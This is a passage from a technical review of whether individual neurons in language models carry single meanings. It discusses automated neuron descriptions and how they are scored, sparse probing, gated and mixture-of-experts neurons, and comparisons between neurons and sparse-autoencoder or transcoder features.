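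This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. A neuron that responds strongly to one concept and faintly to many others gets low recall, even if the faint responses hardly affect the model. But the low precision is harder to explain this way, since it means text that fits the description often doesn't activate the neuron at all.

Huang and colleagues explain how such descriptions could score so well. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but be described as activating on "2000 and 2001". The scoring detects this error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the chance of detecting the error is about 0.05 percent.

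In their other test, which is causal, the researchers record a neuron's activation while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then insert it while the model reads "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001.

Tests of this kind covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and involved swapping whole groups of neurons as well as single ones. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though descriptions that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect.

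The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer as predicted, so a high-scoring description is a poor guide to which neurons to edit. Some descriptions may still be accurate, because a neuron can respond to a concept that many other neurons also represent.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, traced part of the problem to how explanations are scored. They took neurons with known or well-fitting labels and doubled the number of inputs each label covered by adding random ones. The new labels were too broad, so a useful measure should give them a lower score.

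| Measure | Neurons for which the score fell |
|---|---|
| Share of top examples that fit the label | 0% |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 60% |
| Correlation on evenly sampled examples | 99.9% |

Checking only the top examples can't reveal that a label is too broad. If a neuron responds only to pets, "animals" fits every top example as well as "pets" does. Top-and-random scoring often misses this error too. Feldhus and Kopf report that language models tend to write descriptions that are too broad. Sampling examples evenly avoids the problem but requires many more examples when a neuron is rarely active.

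### Have better describers closed the gap?

Newer methods produce better labels for a neuron's strongest examples, but there is little evidence that these labels fit the rest of its activity. The largest effort is *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce. It describes all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, at about five cents per neuron.

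A language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions from a neuron's top examples, and a simulator trained for the purpose was used to pick the best. Candidates' scores can vary widely, ranging in one example with five candidates from 0.01 for a vague phrase about technical information to 0.86 for word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. The automatic method is therefore at least as good as a person at this task, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

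The rise from Bills et al.'s average of 0.151 to 0.61 exaggerates the improvement, though. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with an ordinary language model as the simulator, the average fell to 0.38, and the expert's average fell to 0.34. They warn that a specially trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that people can't follow. They also used a different model and different text, and in their setup even Bills et al.'s way of presenting examples scored above 0.151.

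The scoring examples also favoured strong activations more heavily, with each set containing the 20 strongest held-out excerpts and only five random ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't capture a neuron's full behaviour, which matters because Cammarata's 2026 audits found neurons less clean at lower activations. They also saw "bible" neurons activating on text unrelated to the Bible, and mentioned superposition as a possible cause.

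In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how high a score one could get without any description. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts before the random ones. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that used only this order scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations from the descriptions scored 0.160. The simulator may not have used the order, and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. Still, a score of 0.16 is poor evidence for a description if knowing which excerpts are strong is enough to beat it.

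Descriptions do carry some information, however. Chen also tested features from a sparse autoencoder on ordinary stretches of text, where the position of the strongest token varied. Correct descriptions scored 0.331, while shuffled ones scored 0.013. Chen's results cast doubt on the size of published scores, but they don't show that published rankings of descriptions are wrong.

Other researchers allow more than one description per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) lists three for a neuron in GPT-2 XL's layer 47: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models split a broad description into parts, group similar parts, and revise each group's description to improve its score. They counted 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2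 to 2.5 in those of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

These counts depend on how finely the method splits and groups descriptions, so they are not counts of unrelated concepts. One of the examples separates causation from the use of prepositions, though the two could easily overlap in text. But several descriptions can capture a mixture that a single label would hide.

The revisions raised Liu and colleagues' scores by about 0.05–0.10, to 0.39–0.66. They too started from high-activation texts, so all of a neuron's descriptions could omit a concept that activates it only weakly.

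## Which neurons come close to a single meaning?

The methods in the previous section start from a neuron and look for a description of it. Researchers can also start from a concept and look for the neuron that best indicates it. This search finds much better candidates for neurons with a single meaning, but it can't show how common such neurons are, because it picks the best one out of thousands.

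### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons. To find neurons for French, they shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between French passages and passages in other languages. They trained a classifier on the shortlist, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until only k were left. If a probe with k = 1 recognises French in new passages, a single neuron carries enough information to do so.

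"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The neurons that came closest to a single meaning were mostly in the middle layers and responded to the context as a whole, such as French text, code in the Go programming language, or US patent documents. One neuron activates on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that also use it, so it may help later layers distinguish Go from those languages.

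Setting a single neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8 percent and barely changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 percent. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the largest probably has many other neurons that carry information about French.

Even these neurons have exceptions. The French neuron also activates on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons stay inactive in comments. The researchers thought the context neurons looked monosemantic, but they considered this extremely hard to prove because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

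A neuron can also get a good probe score when its label is wrong. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which are rare among randomly chosen tokens and so hardly affected the score. This neuron may well have a single meaning, but one broader than the probe's label. Another neuron, which identified hockey players, turned out to respond to Canada.

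### Word pairs in the early layers

The results were very different in the early layers. The researchers probed for 21 word pairs whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security". For each pair, they found many neurons that activated on the pair but not on either word in other combinations. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also activated on many unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

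The summed activations of three such neurons still identified "social security" almost perfectly.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| prime factors | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| hot dog | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| real estate | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase, so a list of its strongest examples might not include "social security". But the sum of the neurons' responses is highest for "social security", and a threshold of 10 separates it from the other phrases. This works well for phrases because at most one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so responses to different phrases never add together.

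Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. It counts against Linsefors's expectation that such neurons don't use superposition. But the researchers added up the activations themselves, and a probe can't show whether later layers do the same. Cammarata's objection to the old car circuit in InceptionV1 was that no later neuron used the combination.

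A probe can need several neurons even without superposition. The researchers found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent living female footballers by combining these two neurons with one for football, and each of the three would still have a single meaning.

### Clear roles without a topic

Many neurons have a function that people can describe but that isn't a concept like French or chess. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), Voita and colleagues (2024) found neurons that detect particular tokens and n-grams (short sequences of tokens), and Stolfo and colleagues (2024) found neurons that regulate the model's confidence or its preference for common tokens.

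A confidence neuron is hard to recognise from its value vector. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the model divides it by its length before the final readout, and the output matrix ignores the third dimension. The first word's score is ten times the first coordinate, and the second word's is ten times the second. If the stream is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, the scores are 6 and 8, and the second word gets a probability of 88 percent. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the length rises to 13, the scores fall to 2.3 and 3.1, and the probability drops to 68 percent. The neuron lowers the model's confidence without favouring either word, but vocabulary projection would not reveal this because the neuron's value vector gives both words a score of zero.

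"Interpretable" is a wider term than "semantic", because a positional neuron, which tracks how far into the text a token is, would be easy to describe but have no topic. Dead neurons, which never activate on ordinary text, have no meaning to find, so including them in the total lowers the share of neurons with a clear meaning.

Shilov and colleagues looked for roles of this kind without specifying them in advance. For ten million prompts, they recorded which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most affected the prediction, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. Many of the groups had grammatical or word-level roles. One group of nine neurons in the early layers detects the plural ending "-s", and a group of two in layer 29 makes the token "fraction" less likely. Another group of seven helps copy a name from earlier in the text, whatever the name is.

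The clearest case is a set of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six usually changes the prediction substantially, but removing any one does almost nothing, so even this easily described role isn't localised in one neuron. On held-out text, groups like this explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3 percent of prompts. The other prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or on small sets that the search missed.

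### Neurons that recur between training runs

According to Shilov and colleagues, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found families of neurons that independently trained models share. Such neurons are unlikely to be accidental mixtures of meanings, because those should differ between training runs.

Researchers can look for shared neurons by running the same text through two models and correlating each neuron in one with every neuron in the other. The best of several thousand correlations will be fairly high by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as randomly rotated neurons. In Bricken et al.'s two one-layer models, most neurons had no close counterpart.

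A shared neuron can still have more than one meaning, though, if recursive generalisation leads several runs to add the same related patterns.

### The two signs of a gated neuron

The sign of a gated neuron's activation depends on both its gate input and its linear input, because SwiGLU shrinks a negative gate input without setting it to zero.

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
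| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

A positive activation can therefore arise in two ways, and so can a negative one. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A label can miss what a neuron does when its activation is positive or when it is negative, as with the neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer. Shone and Dunlap found that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, and its automatic description doesn't mention John.

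In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use negative gate inputs. In each layer, they took the 1 percent of neurons whose gate inputs were distributed least like a bell curve and set only their negative gate inputs to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 143 of 14,336 neurons per layer.

This made Llama, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. To control for general damage, which could impair grammar along with everything else, the researchers also altered enough of the most ordinary neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount, which took 40 percent of them in Llama. Grammar stayed largely intact, while errors on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by about 11 percentage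 points, compared with 4 for the selected neurons.

Together, the two results are good evidence that negative activations matter for grammar in particular. They don't show that any of the selected neurons has a single meaning, because the researchers altered thousands of neurons across the model at once. But a label based only on positive activations would leave out what these neurons do for grammar.

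### Tigges et al. and mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its small feed-forward networks, called experts. It can therefore have far more neurons than an ordinary (dense) model that does the same amount of computation per token. If neurons mix meanings because there are too few of them, neurons in mixture-of-experts models should come closer to a single meaning than those in dense models.

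Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of activations among the experts' neurons and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent. This partly answers the worry that a label covers only a neuron's strong activations, since the weak ones matter little for the average prediction. A small average rise could still hide larger damage to rare abilities.

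To find out what a neuron does when it is strongly active, the researchers then traced which earlier neurons had activated it and how later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. A neuron that responds to two kinds of text has one mode if the network activates it and uses its output in the same way for both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

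AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
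- From the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is the most impressive, because it measures whether a description captures the neuron activity that the model depends on. The first is weaker than it looks. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of the passages that strongly activate it and 5 percent of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

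The sparsity figure also depends on which neurons are counted. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, but keeping the rise in loss below 2.9 percent still takes 12 percent of them.

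### Does the router make the neurons look clean?

In the two models that inneratom-ai checked, the router's sorting of tokens explained much of the selectivity. That sorting may matter less in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, provide related evidence from six models, including this one. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the output, which is its activation times the length of its value vector times the router's weight for its expert. They then took the highest-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer for each of nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

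Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent. Two random selections of neurons would share about 6 percent. Some of the overlap arises because the router sends similar text to the same experts. To account for this, the researchers calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap also remained when they divided each neuron's score by how often the router had used its expert.

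So neurons in these models specialise to some degree, beyond what the router does. But a domain is much broader than a concept. A neuron that matters for medicine might respond to one drug, to all drug names, or to several unrelated things that are common in medical text. On average, only 28 to 40 percent of a group's top neurons were in the top set for that group alone. The format also mattered, since multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks on the same subject shared only about 35 percent of their top neurons.

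### How common are clean neurons?

Published estimates of the share of interpretable neurons differ greatly. Cammarata recalls that the OpenAI project on GPT-2 XL, which he started, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, whereas he estimates 90 percent for neuron poles in Qwen3-32B. The two figures come from different models and tools, and also from different tests. The OpenAI project measured how well a short description predicts a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether the things that activate a pole belong together. His Titanic neuron also responds weakly to related topics, so it could do badly on OpenAI's test and well on his.

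Cammarata considers any single score only a rough guide. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons showed no arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. Nobody has yet published an independent check of the 90 percent figure, though inneratom-ai plans one.

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal standard, that the basic units of a model should be both faithful and stable. Neurons are perfectly faithful, because together they reproduce the layer's output exactly, but they score only 0.5 percent for stability. Features from sparse autoencoders score 68.2 percent for stability, but they account for less than half of the variation in the original vectors.

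Stability here means roughly that few enough units are active, in different enough directions, for someone to tell from the combined vector which ones produced it. The toy layer in the first section isn't stable, since two different sets of active neurons gave the same output, (2, 0). However, a researcher who records the neurons' activations directly doesn't need to recover them from the output. The low score is therefore a problem for reading neurons from the residual stream, but it is little evidence of how many concepts each neuron responds to.

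### What predicts a clean neuron?

Neurons in later layers tend to come closer to a single meaning, at least in Pythia. Elhage et al.'s toy models suggest that neurons in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive unless several parts of a pattern are present. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers, where the word-pair neurons are. The evidence is indirect, and researchers can't repeat the measurement on Llama models, whose feed-forward layers have no biases. Early layers also contain neurons with clear grammatical roles, such as those for plural endings, so depth better predicts whether a neuron responds to a topic than whether people can interpret it.

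How common a concept is also matters, as it did in Elhage et al.'s toy networks. Gurnee and colleagues found that the smallest models represented parts of speech about as compactly as the largest, but that only larger models had separate neurons for facts about people, such as their occupations.

Extra neurons can, however, make a broad concept harder to find in a single neuron. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. Each would be more specific, but a probe for capital letters would need several of them. Someone who looked only for the broad concept would wrongly conclude that the larger model's neurons had less clear meanings.

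*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why both the number of neurons and the rarity of concepts should matter. It assumes that each input contains only a few of many distinct concepts and that activations can't be negative. Under these assumptions, the best code gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads concepts over several. The assumption about activations fits ReLU neurons but not gated ones, whose activations can be positive or negative.

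In the inneratom-ai measurements of dense models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. A typical neuron in the larger, wider model is therefore important on fewer tokens, which leaves less room for unrelated meanings, even though the model needs more neurons in total.

Training a model to use few neurons at a time has a more direct effect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that uses only its most active neurons for each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons based on the examples that activated them most strongly, then used each description to sort 20 new examples into active and inactive. Its accuracy was 87 percent, a relative improvement of 43 percent over a dense model with the same prediction error. This implies about 61 percent accuracy for the dense model, not far above the 50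 percent expected from guessing.

The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, including planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. The active test examples favoured strong activations, so the score is less informative about weak ones. Neurons in Bricken et al.'s model with only one active neuron per layer were still polysemantic, which suggests that sparsity works best when several neurons can be active together, so that different neurons can represent different concepts.

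## Are learned features easier to interpret than neurons in current models?

Bricken and colleagues found learned features far easier to interpret than neurons, but their transformer had only one feed-forward layer, with 512 neurons. Comparisons in larger open models show a much smaller gap. Learned features still do better on weak activations and on narrow concepts such as particular phrases. Neurons do about as well at strong activations. Many of the features that activate most often are close copies of single neurons.

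### Transcoders and SAEBench

Recent comparisons often use transcoders alongside sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input of a feed-forward layer, x, and predicts the layer's output, y:

z = f(Wx + c)

y ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here z holds the feature activations, the function f sets most of them to zero, and dⱼ is the direction that feature j adds to the output. These equations have the same form as a feed-forward layer, so researchers can compare a feature's input and output weights directly with a neuron's key and value. They also label features much as they label neurons, using the examples that activate them most strongly, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

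*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) is a set of tests that has become the standard way to compare SAEs. Researchers can also run most of the tests on neurons, and each test measures something different.

| Test | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | Have a language model describe a unit, then use the description to pick out the passages that activate it | Can we describe the unit in words? |
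| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a chosen concept on a few units | Does any unit indicate this concept? |
| Absorption | Check whether the main unit for a concept misses cases that narrower units pick up | Does the unit cover its whole concept? |
| Explained variance | Compare the rebuilt vector with the original | How much do the units leave out? |
| Spurious correlation removal | Set a few units to zero in order to remove an unwanted concept from a classifier | Do a few units contain the whole concept? |

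### Neurons on the same tests

Ye et al. ran these tests on neurons in five models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to Gemma 2 9B, treating each neuron as if it were an SAE feature. They also tried keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token. The table gives their results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 9,216 neurons. The SAE and the transcoder had 16,384 features each. Higher scores are better for every measure except absorption, where lower is better.

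| Units | Automated interpretation | Sparse probing | Absorption | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Neurons in a randomly initialised network | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

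Ye and colleagues concluded that neurons and SAE features are about equally interpretable. For automated interpretation, that seems too generous to neurons when both are compared with a random network. SAE features scored 0.103 above the random network and neurons 0.031, less than a third as much. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons' margin over the random network was about 59 percent of the SAE features' margin.

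The scores are close together partly because even a useless description can score well. Each test set contains ten random passages and four chosen because they activate the unit. If none of the random passages activates it, a judge who always answers "no" is right 71 percent of the time.

When Ye et al. kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token, the score rose to 0.772, almost level with the SAE. This suggests that neurons' weak activations cause most of the gap. But they didn't test a random network with the same restriction, so part of the rise may come from sparsity alone. The ten neurons explained only 16 percent of the variation in the layer's output.

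Sparse probing shows even less about what a model has learned. A network with random weights outperformed the ten strongest neurons, presumably because it still passes on information about which words are in the text.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much these scores vary by chance, running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For automated interpretation, two scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. By that standard, the gap of 0.072 between SAE features and neurons is reliable, but the gap of 0.010 between SAE features and the ten strongest neurons could be noise. The threshold is only a rough guide here because it comes from an SAE trained on the residual stream.

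The SAE's largest relative advantage was in spurious correlation removal, where it scored 0.170 and neurons scored 0.041. But Chanin found that SAEs sometimes scored lower on this test the longer they were trained, and recommended against using it. Ye and colleagues had also found the test unstable.

### Known faults of learned features

A learned feature can be easy to describe and still misrepresent the model. The most obvious problem is that autoencoders, including Bricken et al.'s, do not fully reconstruct the model's activations. The SAE in the table did not capture 30 percent of the variation in the layer's output, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B did not capture 41 percent.

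Absorption is harder to notice. If an SAE has one feature for pigs and another for mammals, both should activate on "pig", since every pig is a mammal. But the sparsity penalty is lower if the mammal feature stays off for pigs and the pig feature also carries the information that a pig is a mammal. Someone who read the mammal feature's strongest examples would probably label it "mammals" and miss the exception. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might activate on 95 percent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 percent.

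Neurons had almost no absorption in Ye et al.'s tests, but the random network had almost none either, so a low score doesn't show that a neuron covers a whole concept.

A third fault is that SAE training can produce readable features that don't correspond to anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues had found similar explanation scores for trained and random transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained transformer and restricted the SAE instead. In some versions, they fixed its encoder or decoder at random values. In another, they let each feature's direction move only slightly from its random start, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

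The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also came close in sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and in a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, these SAEs were only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees and the rest of the SAE trained normally. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the tests, which barely distinguish learned directions from nearly random ones, than about whether ordinary features are real.

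Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so the features an SAE learns can be checked directly against the true ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced it.

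### What a person could read

Because automatic tests are so hard to interpret, Ye and colleagues also had one co-author inspect 50 random units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B. The co-author saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly but wasn't told where the unit came from.

| Units | Surface pattern, such as one word | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
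| Neurons, ten strongest per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons were about as interpretable as SAE features, which supports the paper's main claim. But the annotator found no clear pattern for 72 percent of the neurons and 70 percent of the SAE features, despite looking only at the examples that activated each one most strongly. Transcoder features were more interpretable, mainly because more of them responded to a surface pattern.

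This is a small study with a single annotator. With 50 units in each group, the true shares of readable neurons and SAE features could easily differ by 15 percentage points in either direction. The annotator also wasn't fully blind to where each unit came from. When asked to guess, they recognised 86 percent of the unrestricted neurons, because those neurons' activations were small and varied a lot. Their guesses for the other three groups were close to chance.

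Ye and colleagues then compared the output directions of the transcoder's features with the neurons' value vectors. Only 3 percent of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66 percent had none above 0.3. Neurons that closely matched a feature were easier to interpret. The annotator found a pattern in 23 of 50 of these, but in only 9 of 50 neurons without a match. A year later, a study that compared the weights differently found much more overlap.

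### Splitting a gated neuron in two

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treated the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as two separate units. They based this on the neuron's equation, a = σ(g)·u, where g is the inner product of the input with the gate weights, w_gate, and u is the inner product of the input with the linear input weights, w_up.

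When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product of g and u. We can rewrite the product as

g·u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

The sum u + g is the inner product of the input with w_up + w_gate, and u − g is its inner product with w_up − w_gate. A strong positive activation requires a large (u + g)², and a strong negative one requires a large (u − g)². Positive and negative activations therefore each depend mainly on one direction in the input.

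Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same directions from the gradient, which shows how the activation changes when the input changes slightly:

∇a ≈ u·w_gate + g·w_up

The gradient points along w_up + w_gate when u is about equal to g, and along w_up − w_gate when u is about equal to −g. They call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders.

The gated neuron from the first section, with gate weights (1, 0) and linear input weights (0, 1), has very different activations on three inputs of the same length.

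| Input | g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 8.57 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | −8.57 |
| (4.24, 0) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron's positive side adds its value, v, to the residual stream, and its negative side adds −v. The two effective encoders are roughly perpendicular in the models Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, so we have no geometric reason to expect the two sides to respond to similar text. A neuron with a different concept on each side would count as two clean units here, as it does in Cammarata's audits.

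The approximation applies only to strong activations. It leaves out negative gate inputs. These rarely produce strong activations, but Kong and colleagues found that they matter for grammar.

### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for transcoder features that match one side of a neuron. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input weights are similar to the neuron's effective encoder and its output direction is similar to the same neuron's value, up to sign. Both cosine similarities must exceed 0.6 or 0.7. These features formed a distinct cluster in most of the 13 transcoders they examined.

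Ye and colleagues' search would have missed features that copy a neuron's negative side. They looked for the neuron with the highest cosine similarity, but such a feature has a similarity close to −1 with the value of the neuron it copies.

The table gives figures for four sizes of Gemma 3, from one layer two-thirds of the way through each model. All four transcoders had about 262,000 features, and the threshold was 0.6.

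| Model | Neuron features as a share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two columns differ so much because neuron features are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features. As a result, most of the features active on a given token match a neuron, even though most features on the list don't. This helps explain why Ye et al., who counted each feature once, found so few matches.

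The rise with model size may hold only for this layer and threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares of activations averaged over the second half of each model did not rise steadily, at 48, 53, 43 and 55 percent. The share was 34 percent in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Early layers generally had fewer neuron features.

These copies do not show that neurons have single meanings. The transcoders started from random weights and were not explicitly trained to match neurons, but they learn to imitate a layer made of neurons, so copying an important neuron reduces their error whether or not it has one meaning. For example, neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B responds to both "red" and "transparent". A published transcoder for that layer has a feature that copies this neuron and mixes the same two meanings.

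The copies are better evidence that neurons are useful units for describing what the layer computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to small changes in each input, with the transcoder's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same similarity, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

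They also replaced the feed-forward layers with their strongest neurons and a trained linear map that corrected the output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. So the 16 percent of variance that Ye et al.'s ten neurons explained may understate how much of the model's behaviour such neurons account for. Without the linear map, however, the strongest neurons were a poor replacement for the layers.

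### Do the same features appear in a second training run?

If a feature reflects something in the model, a transcoder trained from a different random start should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features whose input and output weights both had a close match in the other run.

In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. In one with a million, 22,000 recurred, of which 10,500 were neuron features. At both sizes, more than 90 percent of neuron features recurred. The larger transcoder had 32 times as many features but only a little more than twice as many stable ones, and about half of those matched neurons.

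These transcoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each token. The results were very different with JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. A JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain these features. The four Gemma transcoders in the table above also use JumpReLU, so we can't assume that their features that don't match neurons are accidents of training.

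Even for TopK, the comparison may be too strict. Features that didn't match neurons often kept much of their random starting direction, with a median cosine similarity to it of 0.48 in one transcoder. Suppose two runs learn the same direction, but each run's feature keeps a similarity of 0.6 to its own random start. If the two starts are perpendicular to each other and to the learned direction, the finished features have a similarity of 0.64. This is below the 0.7 threshold, so they would count as different despite having learned the same direction.

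### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski used sort evaluations to compare how easy neurons and features are to interpret. In each trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then had to decide which unit a new excerpt activates. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range. This agrees with Ye et al., who found that neurons scored better without their weaker activations. In the first section's terms, the strongest examples of neurons and features are similarly readable, but the features are more specific.

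Sort evaluations test whether we can tell two units apart, which is easier than showing that either has a single meaning. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, and another to tax law. If the ten excerpts for the first neuron include both cats and cars, the judge can easily assign a new excerpt about cats to it. The neuron would score high despite having two unrelated meanings. A low score across the activation range is therefore stronger evidence of mixed meanings than a high score is of a single meaning.

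### Phrases and other narrow concepts

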